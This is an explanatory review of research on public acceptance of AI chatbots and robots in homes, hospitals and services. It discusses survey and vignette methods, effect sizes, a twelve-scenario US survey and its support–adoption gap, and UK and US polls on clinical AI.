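# Public acceptance of AI agents in healthcare, education and service: setting, stakes, role and physical form

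## AI agents that deal with people, and how their acceptance is measured

Socially interactive AI refers to AI systems, with or without a body, that detect and respond to what people say, feel or do. Chatbots are the most familiar kind, but the term also covers talking robots and systems that monitor a patient and call a nurse.

At a hospital in Paris, Alameda-Pineda, Addlesee and colleagues had a humanoid robot named ARI chat with elderly outpatients and their companions (*Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare*, 2024). In a school, a tutoring program may ask a pupil how she reached her answer and then offer a hint. An online shop may leave a complaint about a late parcel entirely to a chatbot. When Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues asked Americans about 100 uses of AI, customer service without human involvement was among the five they had encountered most often (*Public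 Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, 2025). Public offices also use chatbots. Aoki's 2020 experiment in Japan dealt with one that helps residents sort their waste and another that supports parents, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a University of Manchester literature review by Biały, Elliot and Meckin.

Developers want to know what people accept because an agent that patients or customers refuse to talk to is useless. *Surveying Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* points out that in medicine, attitudes to sharing health data matter too, because these systems run on that data. Public views can also inform government decisions about AI. In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, told US federal agencies to let users and the public comment, where appropriate, on "high-impact" AI and to use the comments in their decisions.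 In 2026 King's College London published a poll of 2,093 British adults on AI in the health service, while a national commission was considering how to regulate it. The public seems to want a say. Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that 46% of respondents thought public support should be the more important test of an AI tool, while 18% put finances first.

The people who measure acceptance often have an interest in the result. Biały and colleagues observe that much of this research aims, openly or tacitly, at successful deployment and assumes that adoption will happen. Asking people what would make them comfortable with a care robot, for example, skips the question of whether they want one.

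### Setting, stakes, role and embodiment

Setting is the place or institution where people meet the agent, such as a home, a hospital or a shop. Stakes are how much someone can gain or lose there, including through the agent's mistakes. Role is the job the agent does for or to a person, such as guiding, monitoring, advising, deciding or caring. Embodiment is whether the agent has a physical body and, if so, what kind. A chatbot has no body, while a robot may run on its own or be teleoperated, meaning that a human controls it from a distance in real time. Researchers call one concrete combination of setting, stakes and role a scenario.

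For a hospital robot that gives directions, the setting is the hospital, the role is guiding, and the physical form is a machine that can point or lead the way. One patient in the Paris trial considered the stakes low, because a wrong direction causes delay and irritation, which is nothing like a medical intervention gone wrong. Another worried that "a simple mistake could disorient someone". Both views are reasonable, because the stakes depend on who gets lost. The hospital examines people with suspected dementia, and getting lost is worse for them than for a visitor with a map on her phone.

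Two uses of a healthcare robot can differ mainly in setting, role, stakes or physical form. In *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), a project in which participants helped to design robots for several healthcare sites, the guiding role mattered less at a site where patients already knew the building, and the robot there served mainly for recreation and therapy. A robot can also have several roles within one department. Participants in *Exploring the Use of Social Robots to Prepare Children for Radiological Procedures* (2025) imagined a guide, a waiting-room entertainer and a helper that talks a child through the scan. They wanted different things from each. The guide, for instance, had to be tall enough for people to see it in a crowd and quick enough not to keep the radiographer waiting. If the same guide led a frightened father to the emergency department, the stakes would be higher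 but little else would change. If a phone gave the directions instead, the agent would no longer have a robot's body.

OMB treats AI as high-impact when a decision or action rests mainly on its output and has a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. This definition combines stakes (the effect on people) with role (how much the decision depends on the AI). The same software can fall outside the definition if its output is only a minor input to an official's decision. A researcher who wants to attribute a change in opinion to the stakes alone has to keep the role constant, which is hard to do with realistic examples.

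### Five ways of asking

An opinion poll puts the same questions to a sample of a population, and how the pollster finds that sample matters as much as its size. DSIT (2026), the British science and technology department, drew 83,694 addresses at random from the Royal Mail's list and ended with 30,698 usable respondents. If these were a simple random sample, a result of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about half a percentage point either way, compared with about seven points for 200 respondents. Over many repeated surveys, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. But the interval accounts only for random sampling error, and not for the roughly four in five adults at the sampled addresses who did not answer and may think differently. Many pollsters use a less rigorous method and draw their sample from an online panel, as the firm behind the King's College poll did.

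Poll questions also tend to be broad. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) asked adults which public services they would trust to use AI for some of their tasks, and 32% chose healthcare, 31% education and 19% social care. Some may have pictured a booking system and others a bedside robot.

Respondents have less to imagine when a survey asks about specific uses of AI. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun (2025) had 197 laypeople, recruited without requiring any expertise in AI, judge ten uses, including an AI lawyer and digital medical advice. Eriksson and colleagues had each of their 589 participants rate twelve randomly chosen uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant. Differences between the uses accounted for 37%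 of the variation in individual ratings, so acceptance depends heavily on both the situation and the person judging it.

Two uses on such a list differ in many ways at once, however, and a survey cannot isolate the difference that matters. In a vignette experiment, the researcher writes a short description, varies one detail, and assigns the versions at random, so that any difference in the answers comes from that detail or from chance. If several details change together, comparing two versions cannot separate their effects. In a 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons, which Biały and colleagues describe, support was 61% when the weapons protected soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41% when they were offensive and worked no better. Because both purpose and effectiveness changed, this comparison alone cannot show how much each contributed to the 20-point difference.

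Other researchers compare an AI with a human doing the same job. Preferring the human is called AI aversion, and preferring the AI is called AI appreciation. In Ipsos' *UK public prefers cautious AI integration in public services*, 52% of Britons preferred to keep human-led triage (sorting patients by urgency) in the health service, while 38% supported using AI to speed it up. Such a comparison measures preference, which is narrower than acceptance, because someone who prefers a nurse may still be content with a machine in some situations.

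All of these methods rely on imagination, whereas in a live interaction study people meet the agent before they judge it. A hidden researcher often controls the robot in such studies, which is called a Wizard of Oz set-up, but ARI conversed autonomously. Between May 2023 and January 2024, 63 patients and companions spent five to ten minutes with it and then filled in a six-question acceptability scale. Scores range from 6 to 30, and a finished consumer product should reach 25. The first group averaged 15.5. After the engineers improved the speech recognition and added a large language model, a second group averaged 20.8.

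The trial's ethics approval confined ARI to a side room of under 20 square metres, to spare patients who did not want to interact with a robot. So when participants gave their views on a robot that shows people the way, they were imagining the guiding, much as survey respondents do.

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Kaplan and colleagues did this in 2023 with 65 studies of trust in AI. The combined estimate is less affected by chance than any single result, but flaws in the original studies carry over into it, and it is too high if researchers don't publish their null results.

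### Cohen's d, and who is compared with whom

Pooling requires a common unit, because one team uses a scale from 1 to 7 and another a scale from 6 to 30. The usual unit is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

d = (average of group 2 − average of group 1) / standard deviation

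In the ARI trial, for example, the two groups' average scores differed by 20.8 − 15.5 = 5.3 points. The standard deviations were 5.88 in the first group and 5.20 in the second, or about 5.4 when combined according to group size, so d is 5.3 / 5.4, or nearly 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the second group was more favourable than about 84% of the first. If individual scores had been spread twice as widely, the same 5.3 points would have given a d of only 0.5.

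By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the improvement in Paris was large. But d measures only the difference between two groups, so it does not show whether either group found the robot acceptable or what caused the difference. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues credit the better software. They are probably right, since the robot looked the same throughout, but they did not assign people to the two versions at random, and the companions in the second group were on average twelve years younger.

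The two groups consisted of different people, so this is a between-person comparison. In a within-person design, the same people judge every version. Suppose Anna gives a chatbot 6 and a robot 5, while Ben, who dislikes all such things, gives them 2 and 1. A within-person comparison shows that each prefers the chatbot by one point. But if Anna rates only the robot and Ben rates only the chatbot, the robot appears to win by three points. Random assignment evens out such differences between groups, but only with enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2, a researcher needs about 390 people in each of two separate groups, or about 200 in all if everyone rates both versions and the two ratings correlate at around 0.5. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a within-person design, in which 200 people rated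 all twelve home and hospital scenarios.

However, people who see every version can work out what the researcher is varying, and may compare the versions in a way that would not occur to them in a real hospital corridor, where they meet only one machine.

### Trust, use and moral justification

These instruments measure acceptability, which is how favourably people judge a use of AI, whether as support for its existence, willingness to use it, or a wish to avoid it. Trust is the belief that a system, or the institution behind it, will do what it ought to. Someone can therefore distrust an institution's record with AI and still like one of its tools. Nesta found that only 40% of the British public trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, yet many of those it consulted about Magic Notes, a tool that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings, thought it could help improve social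 care. The two findings are not strictly comparable, because the people consulted had taken part in Nesta's workshops, which included educational videos and expert-led discussion.

Actual use is also distinct from attitude. A customer who finds no phone number on a company's website uses the chatbot whether or not she approves of it. *Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Population Health* cautions that favourable attitudes do not necessarily lead to adoption, or unfavourable ones to resistance.

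None of this settles whether a use is right. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, separates the two questions, using "acceptance" for the state of opinion and "acceptability" for the moral question. His main case is a nuclear waste repository shared by several countries, whose risks cross borders and extend to future generations who can't be polled. A milder version of this problem arises on a hospital ward, where relatives may welcome a robot that records a patient too confused to be asked.

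Ratings collected by Eriksson and colleagues illustrate how the acceptability of an action can differ from the harm it does. Participants found it fairly acceptable, at 5.24 out of 7, for an organisation to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue. That approval could be badly wrong if such a system were conscious, and the rating is not evidence of whether it is. Persistent rudeness to a voice assistant scored only 2.82, although just a fifth of raters called it risky and it is hard to name anyone it hurts.

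Better consultation can narrow the gap between what people accept and what is ethically acceptable, but *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, which examines three projects to recycle waste water for drinking, concludes that even an ideal participation strategy cannot guarantee an ethically acceptable result. Public views can still contribute to moral argument, and *Descriptive AI Ethics* (2021) recommends using data on them to inform philosophical work on who is responsible for what automated systems do. Taebi proposes using "wide reflective equilibrium", a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which one revises judgments about particular cases, moral principles and background theories until they fit together. Survey answers can supply some of the judgments, and they are as open to revision as the rest.

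### What 251 studies cover

Biały and colleagues give the best overview of which areas researchers have studied. In January 2025 they searched Google Scholar and Crossref for combinations of terms such as "public attitudes" and "artificial intelligence", and found over 1,000 items. They ranked these by relevance, kept about 150, and added works found through references, for a total of 251. These date from 2011 to 2025 and include journal articles, conference papers, opinion polls and industry reports. More than half are from 2023 or 2024.

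| Subject | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 99 | 39% |
| Security | 29 | 12% |
| Healthcare | 26 | 10% |
| Public administration | 21 | 8% |
| Education | 17 | 7% |
| Robotics | 14 | 6% |
| Business | 10 | 4% |

Some studies fall under more than one subject. The table omits several subjects, such as art and self-driving vehicles, and has no separate row for customer service. The largest group of studies is not about any particular use of AI. The education studies mostly survey teachers and students, and few survey the wider public.

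Nearly 60% of the papers rely on surveys and 12% on survey experiments, so most of the evidence describes what people think, and only a small part can show what changes their minds. Wording also makes the papers harder to compare. "Trust" appears more than 100 times per paper on average, but only about a tenth of the papers focus on it, and most authors never define it precisely.

The United States accounts for 28% of the works, Germany for 10%, the United Kingdom for 9% and China for 8%. Only about a tenth compare several countries. Biały and colleagues found very little from Africa or South America. They read only publications in English, which must worsen the imbalance.

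## A survey of twelve scenarios in homes and hospitals

Mathur and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how people weigh a situation against an agent's physical form. In April 2026 they recruited 200 English-speaking adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant read about four services, and each service came in three versions, run by a chatbot, an autonomous robot or a teleoperated robot.

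At home, one agent notices when you are overwhelmed with work and suggests breaks, and another watches over an elderly parent and alerts you if the parent falls and seems to need help. In hospital, one agent notices when you look confused and gives you directions, and another monitors your emotional state as a patient and alerts the care team if you are in severe distress. Mathur and colleagues treated the breaks and directions as low-stakes and the two alerts as high-stakes, so each combination of setting and stakes has exactly one service.

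After each description, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with three statements: that they would actively seek out the service for themselves, that they would actively avoid it, and that they would be glad it existed for others who wanted to use it. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and each step on the original scale equals 0.25.

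Participants also had to assume that every agent performs at least as well as an average human, communicates by voice, and can store and process data from the interaction. The assumption about performance removes one of the main reasons for refusing such a service. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults which occupations they would support automating, first with AI as it was and then with AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations with public support rose from 30% to 58%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Mathur and colleagues' assumption was weaker and didn't mention price, so it probably raised their ratings by less. Friis and Riley also found that people rejected AI therapists and childcare workers however capable the AI was, so the assumption may have raised ratings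 less for an agent that reads patients' moods, which is closer to a therapist, than for a fall detector.

The participants in this survey judged scenarios in which the machines work, whereas the patients who met ARI in Paris judged a real robot, including its faulty speech recognition.

### Willingness to use each service

The table shows average agreement with the first statement, about seeking out the service for oneself. The averages in the last column and bottom row are calculated from the twelve published figures.

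| Service | Chatbot | Autonomous robot | Teleoperated robot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall alert (home, high stakes) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Directions (hospital, low stakes) | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Distress alert (hospital, high stakes) | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Work breaks (home, low stakes) | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

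The highest figure, 0.71 for a chatbot that reports a parent's fall, corresponds to 3.84 on the original scale, just short of "agree". The lowest, 0.43 for a teleoperated robot that suggests breaks, corresponds to 2.72, slightly below neutral, so no scenario met with general refusal.

Averaged over the three agent types, scores for the services range from 0.48 to 0.67, a spread of about 0.19. Averaged over the four services, scores for the agent types range from 0.53 to 0.605, a spread of 0.075. The answers therefore varied about two and a half times as much by service as by agent type. On the original scale, the spreads are about three quarters of a point and less than a third of a point. But the spread across services depends on which ones the researchers picked, and all four are fairly benign. It would probably have been much wider if they had included a robot that advises a family to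 stop treatment, and it would have been narrower if they had used four kinds of reminder.

Mathur and colleagues also combined the three ratings into a single acceptability score, after reversing the one for avoidance, and all twelve versions scored above neutral. The separate ratings in the table are more informative. Both robot versions of the work-break service fall below 0.5 on whether people would seek them out, but people's gladness on behalf of others raises the combined score.

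One possible reason work breaks scored lowest is that nobody asked for the help. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) describes two vignette experiments in which unrequested AI help threatened people's sense of themselves, which made them less willing to accept it. An agent that tells you to take a break implies that you are not managing your own work. However, the hospital guide also steps in uninvited, when it notices that you look confused, and it scored almost 0.10 higher. Perhaps being lost in an unfamiliar building is less embarrassing than being overwhelmed at your own desk, or people may feel that they can decide for themselves when to take a break.

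The chatbot was the most popular version of every service. Its lead over the teleoperated robot was 0.10 for directions and for work breaks, but only 0.02 for the distress alert. The descriptions of the agents also differed slightly, because the researchers adapted the wording to make each version plausible. For example, the chatbot that gives directions sits in a check-in kiosk, while the robots approach people. Someone who preferred the kiosk may have disliked being approached, and might have liked a robot that stayed behind a desk just as much.

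### Why the test statistics are not effect sizes

With only 200 people, some differences between averages could be due to chance. Mathur and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear mixed-effects model, which gives each participant a personal baseline, and running Wald tests on it. A Wald test compares the estimated differences with their uncertainty. The larger the statistic, the harder it is to attribute the differences to chance.

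How large the statistic has to be depends on the degrees of freedom, which here means the number of independent comparisons. Four services allow three, since once you know how three of them differ from the fourth, you know all the differences. If the service made no difference, the statistic would average about 3 and exceed 7.8 only one time in twenty, but it was 265.15. For agent type, with two degrees of freedom, the one-in-twenty threshold is about 6, and the statistic was 56.76. Both statistics are too large for chance to be a credible explanation.

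The third test was for an interaction, meaning that the differences between agents change from one service to another. The statistic for seeking was 9.86 (p = 0.131), below the threshold of about 12.6 for six degrees of freedom. The chatbot's smaller lead in the distress alert may therefore be due to chance.

The statistics of 265 for the service and 57 for the agent don't show that the service matters almost five times as much, partly because the statistic grows with the number of participants. If 800 people had given the same pattern of answers, both statistics would have been roughly four times as large, at about 1,060 and 227, although every average in the table would be the same. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns that with enough data any non-zero difference becomes "significant", and recommends reporting the size of the effect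 first. Gross (2023), in *Effect Size Estimation in Linear Mixed Models*, makes the same point about the type of model used here. The statistic also depends on squared differences, so a difference twice as large gives a statistic four times as large. This is why the ratio of the statistics (4.7) is greater than the ratio of the spreads (2.5).

The published confidence intervals imply that individual answers about seeking had a standard deviation of about 0.31. The gap between the most and least wanted services is then a Cohen's d of about 0.6, which is conventionally medium, and the gap between the chatbot and the teleoperated robot is about 0.24, which is small. The four services account for roughly 5% of the variation in individual answers and the three agent types for about 1%. In the list of 100 uses that Eriksson and colleagues tested, differences between uses accounted for 37% of the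 variation, but that list covered a wider range of uses, including launching nuclear weapons.

Most of the remaining variation in Mathur and colleagues' survey is between people. The 31 participants who strongly agreed that current AI agents have social intelligence (understanding and responding appropriately to human emotions and behaviour) averaged 0.75 on seeking, compared with 0.29 for the 16 who strongly disagreed. That difference is more than twice the spread between services. People who rated their own AI literacy more highly were also more willing.

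For the other two ratings, avoidance and gladness, the interaction was significant at the conventional threshold (p = 0.016 and 0.020). Participants were less glad about work breaks when a teleoperated robot suggested them than when a chatbot did (0.67 against 0.74), whereas all three agents scored 0.75 for the distress alert. However, Mathur and colleagues ran nine such tests without adjusting for their number, and neither result would be significant after a strict correction, which would require p to be below about 0.006. An interaction would still be plausible, because people could reasonably care more about what kind of machine is in their home than about what is on a ward already full of equipment.

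### Setting, stakes and role come as a package

Arranging the averages for seeking by setting and stakes gives a smaller table.

| | Low stakes | High stakes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.48 (work breaks) | 0.67 (fall alert) | 0.58 |
| Hospital | 0.58 (directions) | 0.54 (distress alert) | 0.56 |

The overall averages for home and hospital differ by only 0.02. At home, the high-stakes service scored 0.19 higher than the low-stakes one. In hospital it scored 0.04 lower, a difference that comes from the chatbot and the autonomous robot, since the teleoperated robot scored 0.53 for both services.

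Each cell of the table contains a single service, and the services differ in much more than their setting and stakes. The data therefore cannot show that setting is unimportant, or that high stakes make an agent more welcome at home and slightly less welcome in hospital. The fall alert detects a physical event that anyone in the room could confirm, whereas the distress alert has to infer a feeling, and one participant doubted that AI agents could "accurately detect human emotions". The fall alert also reports to you about somebody else, while the distress alert reports to the staff about you. The agent in the work-break scenario alerts nobody and gives advice that you may not want.

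Two quite different explanations reproduce all four averages exactly, so no statistical test on these answers can show which is right. In the first, people respond to stakes, in opposite directions at home and in hospital, and the agent's role has no influence. In the second, neither setting nor stakes has any influence, and people simply like fall detection, are fairly content with directions, have doubts about mood monitoring and don't want to be told to rest. The truth is presumably some mixture. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge the problem, treating the situation as a whole and leaving open which part of it produced the effect.

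The near-equal results for home and hospital are no more reliable. They could hide a real preference for help at home if the work-break service was an unusually annoying example of such help.

To separate the factors, researchers would need descriptions that change one thing at a time. For example, a hospital guide could lead people to the cafeteria or to the emergency department, and a home device could watch the same parent for a fall or for low mood and alert the same person. In a full factorial design, researchers write a description for every combination of the factors. Two settings, two levels of stakes, four roles and three agent types would need 48 descriptions, and a few of those would be hard to make believable, such as a hospital robot that suggests breaks from work. *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making*, which used this kind of experiment in another field, explains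 that researchers can divide a long list among participants, but that they then estimate some of the effects less accurately or not at all.

More examples of each kind would also help. *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, a review of vignette experiments in healthcare, reports that researchers in one tradition are usually advised to represent each factor in at least five different ways. The peculiarities of any one story then tend to average out. With only one story per cell, the effect of low stakes at home can't be separated from the peculiarities of the work-break service.

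The twelve scenarios work better as a comparison of agent types, because the service stays nearly the same while the agent changes.

### Glad it exists, less keen to use it

In all twelve versions, people were more glad that a service existed for others than willing to seek it out themselves. Mathur and colleagues call this difference in ratings the support–adoption gap. It averaged 0.20, or four fifths of a point on the original scale, and ranged from 0.14 for the chatbot fall alert to 0.23 for both robot versions of the work-break service. The gap was statistically significant in every version after correction for twelve tests. The test statistics also imply that very few people wanted a service more for themselves than for others.

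The averages for all three ratings show how the gap varies. These too come from averaging the published figures over the three agent types.

| Service | Would seek | Would avoid | Glad for others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall alert | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Directions | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Distress alert | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Work breaks | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

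A gap like this can have more innocent explanations than hypocrisy or hidden fear of the technology. Someone who knows the hospital well doesn't need a guide, but can still be glad that other visitors have one. Lack of need is fairly common among people who don't use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that six in ten American non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited privacy or accuracy.

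The avoidance rating helps to distinguish lack of need from rejection. Someone who doesn't need a service should disagree both that she would seek it and that she would avoid it. Someone who rejects it should disagree that she would seek it but agree that she would avoid it. If the two ratings were always exact opposites, their averages would add up to 1. They add up to less than 1 in every version, and to about 0.935 overall, which suggests that some participants were indifferent. The overall total would be about the same if one answer in eight came from people who disagreed with both statements and the rest were exact opposites.

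The same averages suggest that indifference can explain roughly a third of the gap. Average willingness to seek a service was 0.57, willingness not to avoid it (the avoidance rating reversed) was 0.63, and gladness for others was 0.77. The remaining two thirds is the difference between people's gladness that a service exists for others and their willingness not to avoid it themselves. This calculation may understate lack of need, because people who have no use for a service may well answer "neutral" about both seeking and avoiding it, which would give them the same score for seeking as for not avoiding.

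There was clearly some private rejection. Average avoidance never passed the midpoint, but it reached 0.48 for the teleoperated robot that suggests breaks. Its confidence interval implies that the answers were about as spread out as if all five options had been equally popular. The average therefore reflects disagreement about whether to avoid this robot, with many people on each side, rather than widespread indecision.

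When Mathur and colleagues asked an open question about concerns, 73 of the 200 participants wrote that they had none. The average gap was 0.15 in this group and 0.23 among the others. A wider gap among people with concerns is what one would expect if some people privately reject what they publicly support. But the gap is still about two-thirds as large among people without concerns, and for them lack of need or simple tolerance is a more natural explanation.

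Participants rated how glad they would be that the service existed "for others who wanted to use it". This wording favors tolerant answers, because only a fairly strict person would object to a service for others. Someone can think a robot that suggests breaks is silly and still see no reason to take it away from people who like it. The avoidance rating cannot separate tolerance from private rejection, because the same person often rejects the robot for herself and tolerates it for others.

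Participants also gave their approval without being told what the services would cost, who would pay, or whether the hospital would employ fewer nurses as a result. But politeness alone should have made people about equally glad of every scenario, and their gladness varied from 0.67 to 0.86. Averaged over agent types, gladness put the four services in the same order as willingness to seek them. The spread between agent types was only about 0.03 for gladness, compared with 0.075 for seeking, so people cared less about what kind of machine it was when somebody else would be using it.

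The gap can shrink or vanish when the question changes. In *Why (not) use AI?*, Mun, Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople whether each of ten AI applications should be developed and whether they would use it, and scored the answers from −1 to 1. For personal uses, mostly to do with health, development scored 0.68 and use 0.51. This gap of 0.17 is equivalent to less than 0.09 in Mathur and colleagues' survey, whose scale is half as long. For AI that does professional jobs, both scores were 0.18. Saying that something should be developed is a stronger commitment than being glad that it exists for those who want it, which may explain much of the difference between the surveys, though the applications differed too.

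Driverless cars are an older example of people supporting what they would not choose for themselves. Participants in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) thought it most moral for a car to minimise total deaths, even at the expense of its passengers, but preferred to buy one that would protect them. They had a selfish reason, since everyone is safer if other people's cars would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives. Self-interest hardly explains the same pattern for a hospital guide or a reminder to rest, because you gain almost nothing when a stranger uses one.

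Stigma is a more plausible explanation, at least for the distress alert. For *Perceptions of AI-CBT*, Sio, Mann and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten Chinese postgraduates about chatbots that offer cognitive behavioural therapy, and named one of their themes "It's for Others, Not for Me". Some students thought the chatbots suited lonely or introverted people, and one feared that classmates who found out "might think I have problems". But the interviewers excluded anyone who reported a mental health diagnosis, so some students may have been right that they did not need the help. Ten interviews can show that stigma sometimes produces such a gap, but not how much it contributes among American adults, whose gap for the distress alert was close to the average.

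### The parent in the fall alert

The fall alert had the highest scores and the smallest gap. It is also the only service that monitors someone other than the respondent. A participant who agrees to "seek it out for myself" is agreeing to receive alerts about a parent. This blurs the distinction between the respondent's own use and other people's, which may be a large part of why the service scored so well.

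Older parents and their adult children often disagree about monitoring. Berridge (2019), in *Do Older Adults and Their Children Agree about the Use of Location Tracking*, interviewed 18 older women who received home-delivered meals, and 10 of their adult children, about location trackers, sensors in the home and cameras. The children liked all three technologies more than their mothers did, and underestimated their mothers' ability to understand how the devices worked. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* attributes such disagreements to the different risks and benefits each side faces. The child gets peace of mind, while the parent gives up some privacy for a better chance of quick help. Older people in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* worried that if their children knew too much about their daily lives, they would start talking about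 moving them out of their homes.

Potential watchers gave the fall alert its score of 0.67. A survey describing a device that alerts your children when *you* fall could easily produce a lower score, even with the same setting, stakes and technology. This doesn't make the fall alert a bad idea, and a parent who falls may be very glad of it.

### What the survey leaves out

Mathur and colleagues set all twelve scenarios in homes or hospitals, not in schools, shops or public offices. The differences they found between a fall alert and a break reminder therefore give little indication of what parents would think of an AI tutor.

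Participants also did not compare the agents with the alternatives. People who worry about a parent's falls can buy a pendant alarm or ask a neighbour to look in, and a lost visitor can follow the signs or ask at reception. A rating of 0.63 for a chatbot that gives directions is compatible with always preferring a human receptionist, or with preferring the chatbot, for instance because one is embarrassed to ask again. The descriptions also mention no false alarms or missed falls, and the instruction to assume human-level performance discouraged participants from imagining them.

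The sample was unusually familiar with chatbots. Half of the participants used one every day, compared with 24% of American adults in Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, which also found that 51% did not use them at all. By contrast, 72.5% of Mathur and colleagues' participants had never used a robot. Of those who had met an AI agent that seemed socially intelligent, 97.2% said that it was a chatbot. For most participants, then, the ratings of robots were based on a few pictures, a short definition and what they remembered from films. The chatbot's lead of 0.04 over the autonomous robot may therefore reflect familiarity as much as any objection to a physical machine. Participants were also more willing to let an autonomous robot record them at home than a teleoperated one, so the teleoperated robot's low scores may partly reflect unease about a stranger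 controlling it.

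## Healthcare: which uses people accept

Uses of AI in healthcare range from planning staff rotas to conducting psychotherapy, and public support generally falls as the work gets closer to the patient. In the Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), a survey of 8,000 people in the UK, 66% supported using AI for administrative tasks such as sending letters or planning rotas, and 24% did not. For patient care, such as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment, 54% were in favour and 33% against. Support for administrative uses had risen by five percentage points in a year, while support for clinical uses had not changed.

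### From paperwork to psychotherapy

Acceptance varies widely across clinical uses. King's College London asked half of its 2,093 respondents whether they would trust an AI system more, a doctor more, or both about the same "to get the right outcome" in four situations.

| Task | Trust AI more | Trust both the same | Trust doctor more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting skin cancer from photographs | 17% | 27% | 51% |
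| Predicting which patients are most at risk of a stroke | 13% | 26% | 58% |
| Deciding the order of treatment in an emergency department | 10% | 21% | 65% |
| Providing psychological therapy | 5% | 13% | 78% |

The other half compared the AI with a doctor at the end of a long, busy shift, and the share who trusted the doctor more to predict strokes dropped from 58% to 45%. People seem to imagine a rested doctor unless reminded that doctors get tired. The answers show only relative trust, and many people who trust a doctor more may still accept the AI.

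People are also fairly accepting of AI that reads medical images in other surveys. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in November 2024 about several uses of AI. Six of these uses had also been covered in the institute's survey two years earlier. Perceived benefits outweighed concerns for only three of the six, including using scans to assess cancer risk. They had also outweighed concerns for robotic care assistants in the earlier survey, but no longer did. Even for cancer detection, 64% worried that professionals would rely on the technology at the expense of their own judgement.

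People are more divided over using an app to check symptoms than to book an appointment. In a Health Foundation survey in England, 76% of people said they would be happy to use the health service's app to book hospital appointments. Only 49% said they would be happy to use it for AI-generated advice about non-urgent care, and 32% said they would not. Both uses involve the same app, so dislike of apps cannot explain the difference.

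Americans are most reluctant to trust AI with their medicines. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) asked 1,000 adults which tasks they would "only trust a human healthcare provider" to do, rather than an AI agent. Adjusting medicines came first, at 63%, followed by addressing concerns about medicines (58%), emotional support (55%), judging whether a medicine is necessary (53%) and interpreting lab data or health records (51%). Only 32% reserved dietary advice for humans. Emotional support ranks lower here than therapy does in the British poll, perhaps because it is a milder request that friends can also meet.

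AI therapy itself gets little support in the United States either. YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* found that 23% would be very or somewhat comfortable working with an AI therapist, and 55% thought AI was worse at therapy than professionals. Some people object in principle, and better software would not remove that objection. But many have no firm view. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support with depression, 17% said help, 36% said hurt, 14% said neither, and 33% were not sure. Opinion was closer on support for stress, with 22% saying help and 29% saying hurt.

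### Why the polls disagree about the level of support

King's College London found less support than the Health Foundation did when it asked a similar question. It asked whether people supported or opposed the health service using AI to help staff make clinical decisions, for example about a diagnosis, test result or treatment. In its survey, 37% were in favour and 38% against, compared with 54% and 33% in the Health Foundation's.

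The neutral answer in the King's poll, which 23% chose, doesn't fully explain the difference, because among people who took a side, about 49% were supportive in that poll and 62% in the Health Foundation's. The wording doesn't explain it either, since King's described the AI as helping doctors, which should have made it more attractive. The surveys took place about six months apart and used different online panels. Whether "most people support" clinical AI therefore depends on the survey, and comparisons between uses within a single survey are more reliable.

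People are also more willing to accept AI when they are told that staff will check its decisions. The Health Foundation described six uses of AI to its respondents, telling half that staff would check the AI's decisions and the other half that nobody was expected to. Among those told about checks, 50% were happy for AI to choose a medicine or course of treatment for them and 35% were not. Support was markedly lower in the other group, and the drop was largest for diagnosis and treatment. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops that Ipsos ran for the foundation with 78 people, who largely supported AI in healthcare on condition that it was accurate and that humans oversaw it.

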